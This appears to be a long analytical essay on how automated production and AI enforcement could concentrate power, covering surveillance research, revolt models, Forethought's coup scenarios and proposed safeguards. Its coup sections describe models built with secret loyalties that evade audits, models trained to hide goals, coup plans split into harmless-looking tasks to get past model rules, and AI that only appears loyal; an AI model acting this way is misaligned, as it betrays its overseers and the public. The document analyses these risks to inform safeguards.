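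Some of Xu's evidence that government became less generous is weaker. Counties with the new street cameras produced about 11% less oilseed than expected, which he treats as a sign of less support for farmers. But the pilot projects were designed for cities, and growing cities lose farmland with or without cameras. The increase in detentions faded, and by 2017 the pilot counties looked much like the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have detained most of the dissidents they wanted, or that people may have learned to hide.

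### People still do much of the work

Even in China, people do most of the work of acting on surveillance data. The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed in Cheung (2024), argues in *The Sentinel State* that the Communist Party's control owes less to face recognition than to its enormous network of people. A Just Tech article by a researcher who did fieldwork in Shaanxi province in 2023 describes local agents wearing red armbands.

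These agents can do as little as possible, as soldiers sometimes do when they dislike an order. Governments also use machines to counter this. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang on "grid workers", who watch over households and settle local disputes. Many must now carry a phone that tracks their movements and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang and his team found that protests declined in cities that monitored their grid workers this way.

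A ruler can therefore get more obedience from his staff without waiting for robots. Officials have protected their neighbours by quietly looking away, and automated supervision makes this harder. It does less to prevent open refusal, because a tracker can show that an officer is on the right street but cannot make him fire.

Supervising grid workers also costs less than watching the whole population, and the public minds it less. People may find surveillance by machine easier to tolerate than surveillance by neighbours. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged political activity, but digital surveillance harmed trust between people and the government's legitimacy less. East Germany's secret police needed vast numbers of informers, who damaged friendships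 and workplace relationships. A government that relied on cameras might avoid some of the resentment this caused.

### Selling the systems abroad

Beraja and colleagues traced 176 export deals by Chinese companies that make face recognition. A company became about three times as likely to start exporting after it won a police contract in a place with recent unrest, probably because the contract gave it money and data to improve its products. They later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy the technology from China, particularly in years with unrest at home.

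It is less clear that the exports reduce protest. *Can Big Brother Travel?*, a 2025 University of Chicago thesis, argues that scholars have greatly overstated how far China exports digital repression. Companies from other countries also sell this kind of technology. Germany's Bosch supplied security systems for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and an Israeli company sold its tools to Brazil's federal police.

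Cameras are also of little use without reliable databases and officers who follow up the alerts. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in the parts of Kenya covered by its cameras. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found a much smaller initial fall in police figures for Nairobi, and by 2017 reported crime there was higher than before the cameras arrived.

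### Protests that happened anyway

Nairobi still had those cameras in June 2024, when young Kenyans protested against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. Police killed dozens of people, but President William Ruto withdrew the bill on 26 June, the day after protesters stormed parliament. Kenya's official human rights commission counted 82 abductions over the following six months. Surveillance had not stopped the protests, but it may have helped the authorities find people afterward.

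Serbian students began protesting after a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 15 people in November 2024. In December, Amnesty International reported that the authorities had put spyware on the phones of activists and journalists. The protests still grew, the prime minister resigned, and in March 2025 around 300,000 people filled the centre of Belgrade. The president stayed in office, so the protests only partly succeeded. Bangladesh's government could intercept phone calls and cut off the internet, but it still fell in 2024 after the army refused to shoot protesters.

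China has not suppressed protest completely either. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,392 protests and other acts of dissent there in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. Most were about issues like unpaid wages or unfinished flats. Protests can increase in a weak economy even if the police prevent many others, so the rise is consistent with the studies of face recognition. But it suggests that surveillance is better at stopping small groups of organisers than at quieting people who have lost their wages or homes.

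The threshold example helps explain these cases. When anger is widely shared, many people are willing to join a protest early, so detaining a few of them makes little difference. Once hundreds of thousands are in the street, software may be able to identify most of them, but the police can't arrest them all.

Protesters also try to avoid identification. In Hong Kong in 2019, they wore masks, hid behind umbrellas and pointed lasers at cameras. The New York Times described a 74-year-old Chinese petitioner, Zhang Yuqiao, who used to evade the authorities by keeping off the main highways. Now, when he travels to Beijing, he turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys extra train tickets to places he does not intend to visit. The newspaper called the new police systems largely unproven, but avoiding them has made Zhang's trips much harder.

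*When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a paper from the Austrian research institute oiip, calls such tactics self-shielding and asks whether they could become an effective alternative to mass protest. Hiding can also make protests harder to organize. People can still see how large a masked crowd is, but those who leave their phones at home cannot easily tell others where to go, and those who stay off social media do not see how many plan to come.

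Protesters have begun to use AI as well. During the campaign against Kenya's tax bill, the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi built a chatbot that answered questions about the bill, so people could learn what they would pay without reading a long legal text. Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, and his volunteers used AI to reconstruct the faces of masked American immigration agents from the parts that were visible. They said in 2025 that they had identified at least 20 agents. Officers who fear being identified may hesitate to carry out orders, which gives protesters a little leverage.

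### Fear or contentment?

A lack of protest doesn't show whether people are satisfied or afraid. In the threshold example, the same ten angry villagers could produce a crowd of ten or a single protester, so the size of a protest is a poor measure of how many people object to the mayor. Protests could even decline after the police buy face recognition because officials have started to solve problems sooner. Xu's finding that detentions rose while welfare grew more slowly makes this explanation less likely for the Golden Shield.

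Surveys can help if people feel safe answering them. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in China. In a list experiment, half of the respondents get a list of harmless statements, and the other half get the same list plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the Communist Party. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the party. The list experiments put support between 50% and 70%, and suggested that fear of repression kept about 40% of people from protesting against the government.

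Many people accept surveillance of protesters. In late 2022, Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about a system that would identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest. About 41% approved, the lowest share in the five countries they studied. Approval was 33% among Americans under 30 and 51% among those over 60. By October 2025, much of such a system existed, and millions of Americans still joined the "No Kings" marches against President Donald Trump. The marches are only a weak test of whether surveillance deters protest, however, because they were legal and took place in a democracy, so those who attended had little reason to expect a visit from the police.

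Surveillance can also mislead the government that uses it. Xu notes that repression may lead people to hide their opinions even more carefully, which makes the data less reliable. The government might keep detaining known dissidents while millions of other opponents, who had never posted a complaint or stood near a protest, waited for someone else to protest first.

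## What happens when production and enforcement are both automated?

Hidden opponents matter to a ruler only if they might one day act together and win. Economists can roughly estimate what that possibility is worth. In his MIT lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) presents the simplest version of the theory of revolt he developed with James Robinson. A small addition to it shows why productive AI and automated enforcement together could take far more from ordinary people than either would alone.

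### How much owners have to share

The model has a rich elite and a larger group of poorer citizens. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys part of the economy. The citizens then share what remains, and the elite get nothing. Citizens gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the fraction of the economy that the revolt would destroy. If the elite receive 40% of income and a revolt would destroy 20% of the economy, revolting would raise the citizens' income from 60% to 80% of the original total.

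Real revolts often fail, and automated enforcement would make failure more likely. Suppose, then, that a revolt succeeds with probability p, that it destroys a fraction d of income, and that citizens end up with nothing if it fails. The smallest share of income they can hold out for is:

minimum share = p × (1 − d)

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. A revolt destroys a fifth of income. It has a 50% chance of success against human soldiers and police, who may refuse orders, and a 5% chance against machines. Wages make up 60% of income when people do most of the work and 10% when machines do.

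| | People do most of the work (wages are 60%) | Machines do most of the work (wages are 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers and police (citizens can hold out for 40%) | Citizens get 60%, all from wages | Citizens get 40%: 10% from wages and 30% from transfers |
| Automated enforcement (citizens can hold out for 4%) | Citizens get 60%, all from wages | Citizens get 10%, all from wages |

Jobless citizens still do fairly well when enforcement depends on human soldiers, because owners would rather hand over 30% and keep 60% for certain than take an even chance of losing everything. Citizens who face automated enforcement but still have jobs also do well, because employers must pay them to work. Owners can stop sharing only when they need neither citizens' work nor their consent.

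Germany in 1920 was close to a case in which citizens have no force on their side but can still withhold their work. In March, right-wing troops seized Berlin and the army declined to fight them. Workers then held a general strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup's leader, Wolfgang Kapp, gave up after four days.

The table shows shares of income, not living standards. If automation made the economy ten times as large, 10% of it would be worth more than 60% of the old one. But a ruler could then tax citizens down to a 4% share, leaving them poorer than before, and revolt would still not be worth the risk.

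The figures also depend on how much damage a revolt does. If fighting wrecked data centres and power stations and destroyed 80% of income, even citizens who faced human soldiers could demand only 10%.

### Forced labour and votes

The table overstates how well people who work under automated enforcement would do. If they cannot revolt, a ruler could force them to work and pay them much less than 60%. In Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's 2011 model of forced labour, employers can spend money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes it worse for a worker to refuse the job. They use more coercion when demand for labour is high and less when workers have better alternatives. Robot guards and tracking software would make coercion cheaper and escape harder, so these citizens might get anything from 4% to 60%.

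How little they got would depend partly on the kind of work they did. Gartzke argues that governments cannot coerce knowledge work and have to rely on rewards instead. An overseer can weigh a sack of cotton, but he can't easily tell whether a programmer is being slow on purpose. There are exceptions, such as the Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev, who designed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner. Productive AI could remove the protection this gives knowledge workers early, because software can take over desk work before robots improve.

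The simple model also leaves out voting. Figures in *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, suggest that voters can win more than they could get by threatening to revolt. Before taxes and transfers, incomes in the United States, Britain and Finland were almost equally unequal in 2019, with Gini coefficients between 0.505 and 0.512. After them, the coefficients were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Parties, unions and voters' beliefs seem to explain this difference better than Ova's own theory, which is that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires. That theory implies that Finns are much more likely to revolt than Americans, which is hard to believe. Parties, unions and voters' beliefs could also keep citizens' share well above 4% for as long as owners accepted election results.

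Automation would give the owners of productive AI more reason to cancel elections. Suppose such a coup would cost them the equivalent of 20% of national income through strikes, lost trade and payments to soldiers. If wages make up 60% of national income and voters use taxes to raise citizens' share to 70%, democracy costs the owners 10%, so a coup is not worth it. If wages make up only 10% and voters raise citizens' share to 60%, democracy costs the owners 50%, so they would gain from a coup. If automated enforcement cut the cost of a coup to 5%, owners would gain from one even with wages at 60% and most people still in work. Many owners would refuse to take part whatever they stood to gain, but a coup might need only a few who were willing.

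### Why promises lose their value

Owners might try to calm citizens by promising to share the income from their machines permanently. But in Acemoglu's full model, the threat of revolt comes and goes, and the elite share income only while the threat lasts. For example, France's government responded to the yellow-vest protests of 2018 and 2019 with measures worth about ten billion euros, a case Ova cites.

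The model gives a formula for what such a promise is worth. Let q be the chance that any later year is a threatening one, and let β measure how much people value next year's money compared with this year's. A promise of yearly payments, made in a threatening year, is then worth this fraction of a guaranteed payment:

1 − β × (1 − q)

If people value next year's money at 90% of this year's, the results are as follows.

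| How often citizens can threaten a revolt | Value of the promise, compared with a guaranteed payment |
|---|---|
| Every year | 100% |
| Every second year, on average | 55% |
| One year in ten | 19% |
| Never again after this year | 10% |

The bottom row is what automation might bring about. Owners would pay this year, because they were still afraid, and never again.

Acemoglu also considers citizens who remember a broken promise and revolt at the next opportunity. Fear of this punishment can make the elite pay something even in calm years. But the threat depends on citizens getting another opportunity, so as the probability of one, q, falls towards zero, so does the amount the elite can credibly promise for calm years.

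The vote solves the problem in his model because the elite cannot take it back once they have granted it. He assumes this "for now", which is a reasonable simplification for studying how people first won the vote. But it rules out the main danger in an automated economy, which is that the elite could take the vote back.

### Which half matters more?

Three scholars who consider automated production and enforcement together emphasize different parts of the argument. Gartzke, who studies war, starts with force. He argues that as labour became more expensive and capital accumulated in modern times, rulers had to spend more to seize wealth and got less for it, which encouraged democracy and the end of empires. He expects military automation to reverse most of these trends where wealth is easy to seize.

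Gartzke also warns of a second colonial era. He reasons that a state can make, buy or take what it wants, and that robots able to occupy territory without casualties would make taking easier. People in a weak country could then lose their leverage even if their own government never bought robots, and they would have no vote in the country that occupied them.

Carvalho, an economist, starts with production. He expects that once elites no longer need workers or large armies, they will unwind reforms such as public education and see no reason to support a universal basic income. He describes a series of short-sighted steps and denies that they are a conspiracy. In his scenario, the American government tries to stay ahead of China by exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It then finances them, limits competition between them and guards their secrets, until nobody can tell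 where the industry ends and the state begins. The companies buy up their suppliers and raise prices for customers who have already dismissed their staff and cannot easily go back.

If production and enforcement were both automated, the power to stop production would pass from workers, who can strike, to the companies that own the AI. Carvalho suggests that these companies could cut off a country, or a firm they disliked, from the AI that did its work.

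Carvalho adds that people might give up learning difficult skills if they expected AI to outdo them, which would make them replaceable sooner. If advanced AI were cheap, he thinks its makers would have much less market power, but elites would still stop depending on everyone else. His most extreme suggestion, that elites might see no reason for the masses to exist, does not follow from the rest of his argument. Owners who don't need people may neglect them, but they have a motive to harm them only if the two groups want the same land or energy.

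von Knebel reaches a clearer ranking. He considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats to democracy, and gives military automation and cheaper repression a contributing role. One reason is that he doubts whether fear of revolt drove democratisation. von Knebel points out that countries with many armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

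This is weak evidence against the theory of revolt. Unarmed movements have succeeded more often than armed ones, so the number of guns in private hands is a poor measure of how much a government has to fear. Revolutions in neighbouring countries are a better measure, and the studies that use them support the theory.

In the illustration, the ranking depends on what machines have already taken over. Citizens lose 20 percentage points if work is automated while soldiers are still human. If enforcement is automated, they lose nothing while people still do the work, leaving forced labour aside, but they lose 30 points if machines already do it. Von Knebel's ranking therefore fits the early stages of automation better than the later ones.

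Von Knebel also mentions a way revolt might stay credible. Some researchers expect groups outside government to get fully autonomous weapons within two decades. If these weapons raised the chance of a successful revolt from 5% to 25%, citizens could hold out for 20% of income instead of 4%. But he acknowledges that citizens would then have to live among gangs and terrorists with the same weapons.

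### Three routes to a coup

All of this could happen without anyone planning it, but someone might also do it deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group, or one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The AI they describe would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which is far beyond what existed when they wrote.

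A leader could openly build a workforce of machines that obey him. Suppose a president insists that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and a threat of war leaves little time to argue. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The president would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out.

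Machines could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. If the army bought robots years later that ran on a descendant of those models, its inspectors might not find the loyalty, especially if the company's AI were much better than theirs. Researchers had already trained models to hide their goals by 2025, though the deception was crude and easy to detect.

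The remaining route is to keep the best AI for oneself. A few executives or officials with sole access to it could hack into the army's robots or build their own force in automated factories. A head of state could also avoid violence for a long time by using the AI to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and prosecute his opponents, until nobody could stop him from dissolving parliament.

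These routes support each other, because someone with much better AI than the auditors could more easily hide a secret loyalty from them. Some routes are more plausible than others. A secret loyalty has to last through several generations of models without a single leak, and sole access requires a large lead over competitors. The open route requires neither secrecy nor a lead. If each operator could control enough machines, a ruler might need only a few hundred loyal people, even before the machines were fully autonomous.

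All three routes could lead to the same outcome. If AI could do the country's work, Forethought expects that a new ruler could ignore strikes and civil disobedience. Under those conditions, the strike against Kapp would have given him no reason to give up. The ruler could even replace the people who had helped him.

A general who is asked to join a plot has to believe that he will get his reward, and he might foresee that a leader with an army of machines will have no reason to give it to him. Citizens face the same commitment problem, but here it works in their favour, because a plotter who needs a dozen accomplices may struggle to recruit them. It offers no protection against a plotter who needs nobody, or against one whose accomplices each assume that he will discard only the others.

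A seizure of this kind would look very different from gradual concentration.

| | Gradual concentration | Deliberate seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or decades | Perhaps days, after long preparation |
| Who acts | Many firms, ministries and voters with ordinary aims | A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company |
| What it needs | Machines that cost less than people | Very capable AI that obeys a few people |
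| Possible warning signs | Taxes on wages bring in less of the revenue; strikes win less; welfare grows more slowly than the economy | One developer is far ahead; leaders want systems that put their orders above the law; developers shut out auditors |

These warning signs are untested inferences from how each process would work. Signs of gradual concentration would mostly appear in public statistics, though people could still disagree about what they meant. Evidence of a planned seizure would be inside a company or a ministry, where few people could see it.

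The slow process could also make a coup easier. Forethought expects mass job losses to cause the kind of turmoil in which coups become more likely, and thinks citizens would resist less effectively if the government no longer relied on their taxes.

### Acting in time

In the illustration, citizens who have lost their jobs but still face human soldiers can win 40% of income. But they have to act before machines replace the soldiers, and they may not be angry enough to act until their jobs are gone.

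Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) predicts a real backlash against AI in the United States if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. The president's party has tended to lose about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. The essay describes the threshold as speculative. When it appeared, no more than 1% of voters in a Fox News poll had named AI as the country's most important issue.

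The essay also argues that people win social contracts by fighting for them. President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers occupied factories and the populist senator Huey Long demanded something more radical. AI companies have offered a bargain before anyone has organised to demand one. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week, and Anthropic has proposed taxes on computing. Free Systems compares these ideas to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. It argues instead for rules that take effect automatically, so that companies would start sharing profits once unemployment passed a set level.

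Such a rule would save time in a crisis, but a later parliament could repeal it. Owners who accept it in 2028 because they fear voters may no longer fear them in 2040. Voters would therefore do better to use their leverage to get something that is hard to take away later, such as voting shares, than to get a larger payment.

Even people who see the danger have a reason to wait. Suppose citizens earn 60% of all income today, a revolt would be worth 40% to them, and they will fall to 10% once machines take over both work and enforcement. Their best plan is to keep the 60% for as long as possible and revolt just before they lose their leverage, but they won't know when that is. If they value next year's income at 90% of this year's, they should stop waiting once they see more than about a 7% chance of losing their leverage within the year. Hardly anyone could estimate that risk so precisely.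 Voting for a tax or joining a strike is much less risky than a revolt, so people could sensibly do either much earlier.

People may also get used to their losses. In Ova's model, they become willing to revolt after a sharp fall in living standards, but the willingness fades as they adjust. If the fall is eight times the smallest that would provoke them, the willingness lasts about four to nine years. A slow decline may never provoke them. Ova takes the speed of adjustment from surveys of happiness, which may be a poor guide to rebellion, and concedes that a handful of famous revolutions does not test the idea. If the idea is roughly right, owners face less risk of revolt when automation takes thirty years rather than three.

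Whether AI automates work or enforcement first could matter as much as how quickly it does either. If AI takes over office work while soldiers and police are still human, millions of people will have both a reason to resist and a chance of succeeding. If governments automate the police first, most people will still have jobs and may see little to object to. So far, software is much better at desk work than robots are at making arrests, which favours citizens, but governments have already automated much of their surveillance.

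### Would rivals protect everyone else?

Owners, companies and states compete with one another, and ordinary people have often gained from conflicts among the powerful, especially when one side needed their help. In 1215, English barons made King John promise in Magna Carta that he would not imprison free men unlawfully. The promise did not cover the many unfree peasants, whose help the barons had not needed. Later generations extended it to everyone, but over centuries in which those in power relied heavily on ordinary people's work, taxes and military service.

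Rival owners of automated production and enforcement will court anyone who adds to their strength, including voters where elections matter. A person with no job, weapon or effective vote would have little to offer any of them.

Competition between AI companies gives better protection against a coup than against poverty. Forethought argues that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar AI, because the others could stop it. But ten companies with equally good robots could block each other's coups and still agree that taxes should be low. Carvalho adds that the government might weaken this competition, because it wants its leading companies to reach advanced AI before China's do.

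Rivalry between states used to favour democracy, according to von Knebel. He cites an estimate that countries that become democratic end up with about 20% more output per person. Democracies have also tended to win their wars, partly because their soldiers were more motivated. He sees no obvious reason for democracies to keep these advantages once machines do the inventing and the fighting.

Competition might even put generous states at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries with equally large economies earn 10% a year on their machines. The first gives 40% of the income to its citizens and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 6% a year. The second gives its citizens 10% and grows by 9%. After 25 years, the second country's economy is twice as large as the first's. This example exaggerates the pressure, because no government invests everything it doesn't give away, and a country with nuclear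 weapons can deter a much larger one. The pressure would become serious only if growth were very fast and governments feared an attack.

### Could it become permanent?

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A ruler with obedient machines would have fewer insiders to fear, so automated enforcement could remove the threat of a coup by insiders as well as the threat of an uprising.

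A ruler who controlled both automated production and automated enforcement would still eventually die. Forethought suggests that coup leaders might nevertheless hold power indefinitely by leaving AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. This is a brief remark in a long analysis, and nobody has shown that it would work. The AI systems would have to interpret a dead ruler's wishes in situations he never imagined, while his heirs argued over who now had the right to give orders.

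A regime can last a very long time without being invulnerable. If it has a 5% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a century is less than 1%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, its chance of lasting a century is about 90%. To get the risk that low, a ruler would have to be safe from foreign armies, hackers, faulty software and succession disputes all at once. The ruler's AI systems would also have to be loyal. Forethought points out that a coup might succeed with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and that those systems could later take power for themselves.

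Von Knebel thinks rulers might keep providing basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that autocracies that do so could be the most stable of all because they would have popular support. Cruelty would therefore not necessarily make such a regime more secure.

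## What could keep automated force from serving one person or group?

A ruler who controlled both the economy and the machines that enforce his orders would be very hard to remove, so safeguards have to work before anyone gains that control. Most of these safeguards need the agreement of the people they would restrain.

| Safeguard | Who has to agree | How it could fail | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
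| Limits on live face recognition | Parliaments | Exceptions for security; searches of recorded video | In force in the European Union |
| Constitutional limits on police AI | Judges | Courts act after the harm | Mostly proposals in the United States |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Countries with advanced armies | It might cover only war | No treaty in force |
| Several people to approve an order | The head of government and the legislature | The ruler appoints all of them | Proposal |
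| Several suppliers and outside audits | Governments and AI companies | Every supplier uses the same AI; auditors see too little | Partial and mostly voluntary |
| AI trained to refuse illegal orders | AI companies | The owner retrains or replaces it | Companies have published rules |
| Limits in a supplier's contract | The supplier and the government | The government buys elsewhere | In dispute in American courts |

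### Laws on cameras and police robots

The European Union's AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country that wants these exceptions must pass its own law allowing them, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start using it before they have approval but must request it within 24 hours.

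The ban does less to stop police from filming a protest and running the recording through the software the next day, because the Act allows that under looser conditions. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for defence or national security. A government that called its opponents a security threat could try to hand the cameras to its intelligence service.

Hungary tested these limits in March 2025, when its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and to use face recognition to identify people who attended them. Critics said this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether searching still images soon after an event counts as live use. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June. The police said they would not penalise those who had attended, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

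American police face no comparable national ban. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have usually let police watch what people do in public. Tokson argues that judges assessing a camera network should assume that police will install it everywhere and use it aggressively. He would let police search recorded video without a warrant after someone reported a crime, if they kept to the places and people obviously involved. Courts or legislatures could also restrict these searches to serious crimes and stop the software from reporting crimes automatically. Otherwise, cameras that recorded everything would catch almost everyone speeding or jaywalking at some point, and police could choose to arrest the government's critics for these offenses.

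Tokson would restrict police robots more tightly than human officers. The law lets officers use force partly because they feel pain and fear, which robots do not. He would never let a robot kill to protect itself, and a human operator would normally have to direct any deadly force used to protect someone else. Robots would also lack some powers that courts give officers for their own safety, such as patting down a suspect or checking a house for hidden attackers. Local civilian boards could decide which crimes AI may police, or reject a system altogether.

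Judges would have to accept a new reading of the Fourth Amendment before most of this became law. Their usual remedy for an illegal search, excluding the evidence from a trial, would also not deter a ruler who wanted to clear a square and had no plans to prosecute anyone.

State and local politicians can restrict armed police robots and drones early. San Francisco's supervisors were able to vote on armed robots because a 2021 California law requires police to get elected officials' approval for military equipment. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but left nonlethal ones legal. Such rules do not bind federal forces, which a president would be more likely to use in a coup. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the army out of police work, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send it in anyway.

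### Treaty talks about war

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) counts at least 129 countries in favour of a binding treaty on these weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country with an advanced weapons programme can block a treaty. Human Rights Watch wants to move the negotiations to a forum that can decide by vote. A vote would produce a treaty sooner, but the countries that voted against it could refuse to join.

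The convention's expert group was due to finish its work in time for a review conference in November 2026. Governments would still have to ratify any treaty that followed, so a treaty could not restrain anyone for some time.

A new agreement under the convention might not restrain police at all. The convention covers armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and similar unrest. Its members could give the agreement a wider scope, but the talks have centred on war. The result could resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds at home.

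Human Rights Watch wants the new treaty to cover policing too. The treaty would ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and any autonomous weapon that targets people. The group doubts that such a weapon could tell a peaceful protester from a violent one, and worries that fear of it might keep people away from protests. Human rights law already applies to police. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has said that countries should not use autonomous weapons in war or peace unless their use respects the right to life, but the committee cannot force a government to comply.

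Even the wider treaty would cover only machines that choose their own targets. A few hundred loyal operators could still each direct dozens of machines and approve every target themselves. Human control therefore protects the public only if some of the people in control might refuse orders.

### Who has to approve an order

The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires that the weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. A defence secretary can also rewrite the policy.

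Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. One way is to keep the existing chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to persuade many people. Another is to let large groups of machines act together but require several senior officials to approve their orders. Bigger changes of plan would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an illegal order.

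How well this worked would depend on who the officials were. Suppose a president needs five officials to approve an order, and each decides independently. An official who owes him nothing has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order, and one he chose for loyalty has a 90% chance. Either has a 95% chance of approving a sound order in time.

| | Chance of approval if all five must agree | Chance if four of the five must agree |
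|---|---|---|
| Illegal order, five independent officials | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Illegal order, two independent and three loyal | 3% | 27% |
| Illegal order, five loyal officials | 59% | 92% |
| Sound order | 77% | 98% |

If all five officials must agree, nearly a quarter of sound orders fail, which no army would accept during an attack. If only four must agree, the country can still defend itself when one official disagrees or is out of reach, but a would-be dictator can also get an order through much more easily. Two officials whom the president could not appoint or dismiss would be a stronger safeguard than several more who owed him their jobs. A legislature could require such officials, though an American president would probably argue that this interfered with his powers as commander-in-chief.

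Forethought also suggests a rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising, though it calls this idea speculative. The rule would let soldiers refuse en masse when refusal matters most, as long as the government kept enough human soldiers and could not secretly change the weapons' software.

Other recommendations deal with machines that are secretly loyal to someone. One is that an army buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, so that no single developer could corrupt all of the machines. Even then, one supplier's machines might be enough for a coup if the others had no orders to resist. Forethought also recommends fitting autonomous weapons with a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation, but an enemy who captured the switch could disarm the country.

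Outside auditors would check the machines for hidden loyalties before an army used them. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought cites, teams that could study a model's training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors would therefore need access to data that companies guard. Developers could also divide a model's training among separate teams and keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so others could detect tampering.

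Someone must also be able to see how officials use the AI. Forethought recommends keeping logs that independent reviewers can check and informing legislators from all major parties about high-stakes uses. A single request may look innocent, since finding a weakness in a computer system is a step towards both repairing and attacking it. A pattern of requests over several weeks could make the purpose clearer. But logs help only if someone reads them in time, and a committee would meet too late to stop a coup that took one night.

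### AI that refuses

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, proposes that developers build AI agents to obey important laws even when the people they work for order them to break those laws. An agent working for a government would then have a legal duty much like an official's. O'Keefe and his co-authors think governments should not use agents without such a duty for sensitive work.

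Forethought makes a similar recommendation but sees problems with it. If a president and a parliament made opposite claims about the law, an AI system might be unable to determine which was right. Some steps towards a coup, such as giving AI a secret loyalty, may not be illegal at all. A ruler who already controlled parliament could also legalise his plans. Rules against following illegal orders would therefore be more useful against a sudden seizure of power than against a leader who changed the laws first.

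AI companies have published some rules of their own. Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave, tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests, as soldiers and officials sometimes have. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to undermine people's participation in civic life.

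Companies can adopt these rules, and later change them, without a vote in parliament. A model may also break its published rules, because people keep finding ways to get models to break them. Someone plotting a coup could split the plan into small tasks that look harmless separately, such as drafting a legal memo and scheduling trucks. Forethought therefore recommends that several independent groups try to get models to assist with a coup, and that armies not deploy AI until it resists such attempts far better than it did in 2025.

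### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for every lawful purpose. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

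These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. The government's version of Claude recorded how risky each request seemed, but Anthropic could not see those records either. Anthropic might never have known if the department had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not address what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. In January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause allowing any lawful use.

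On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

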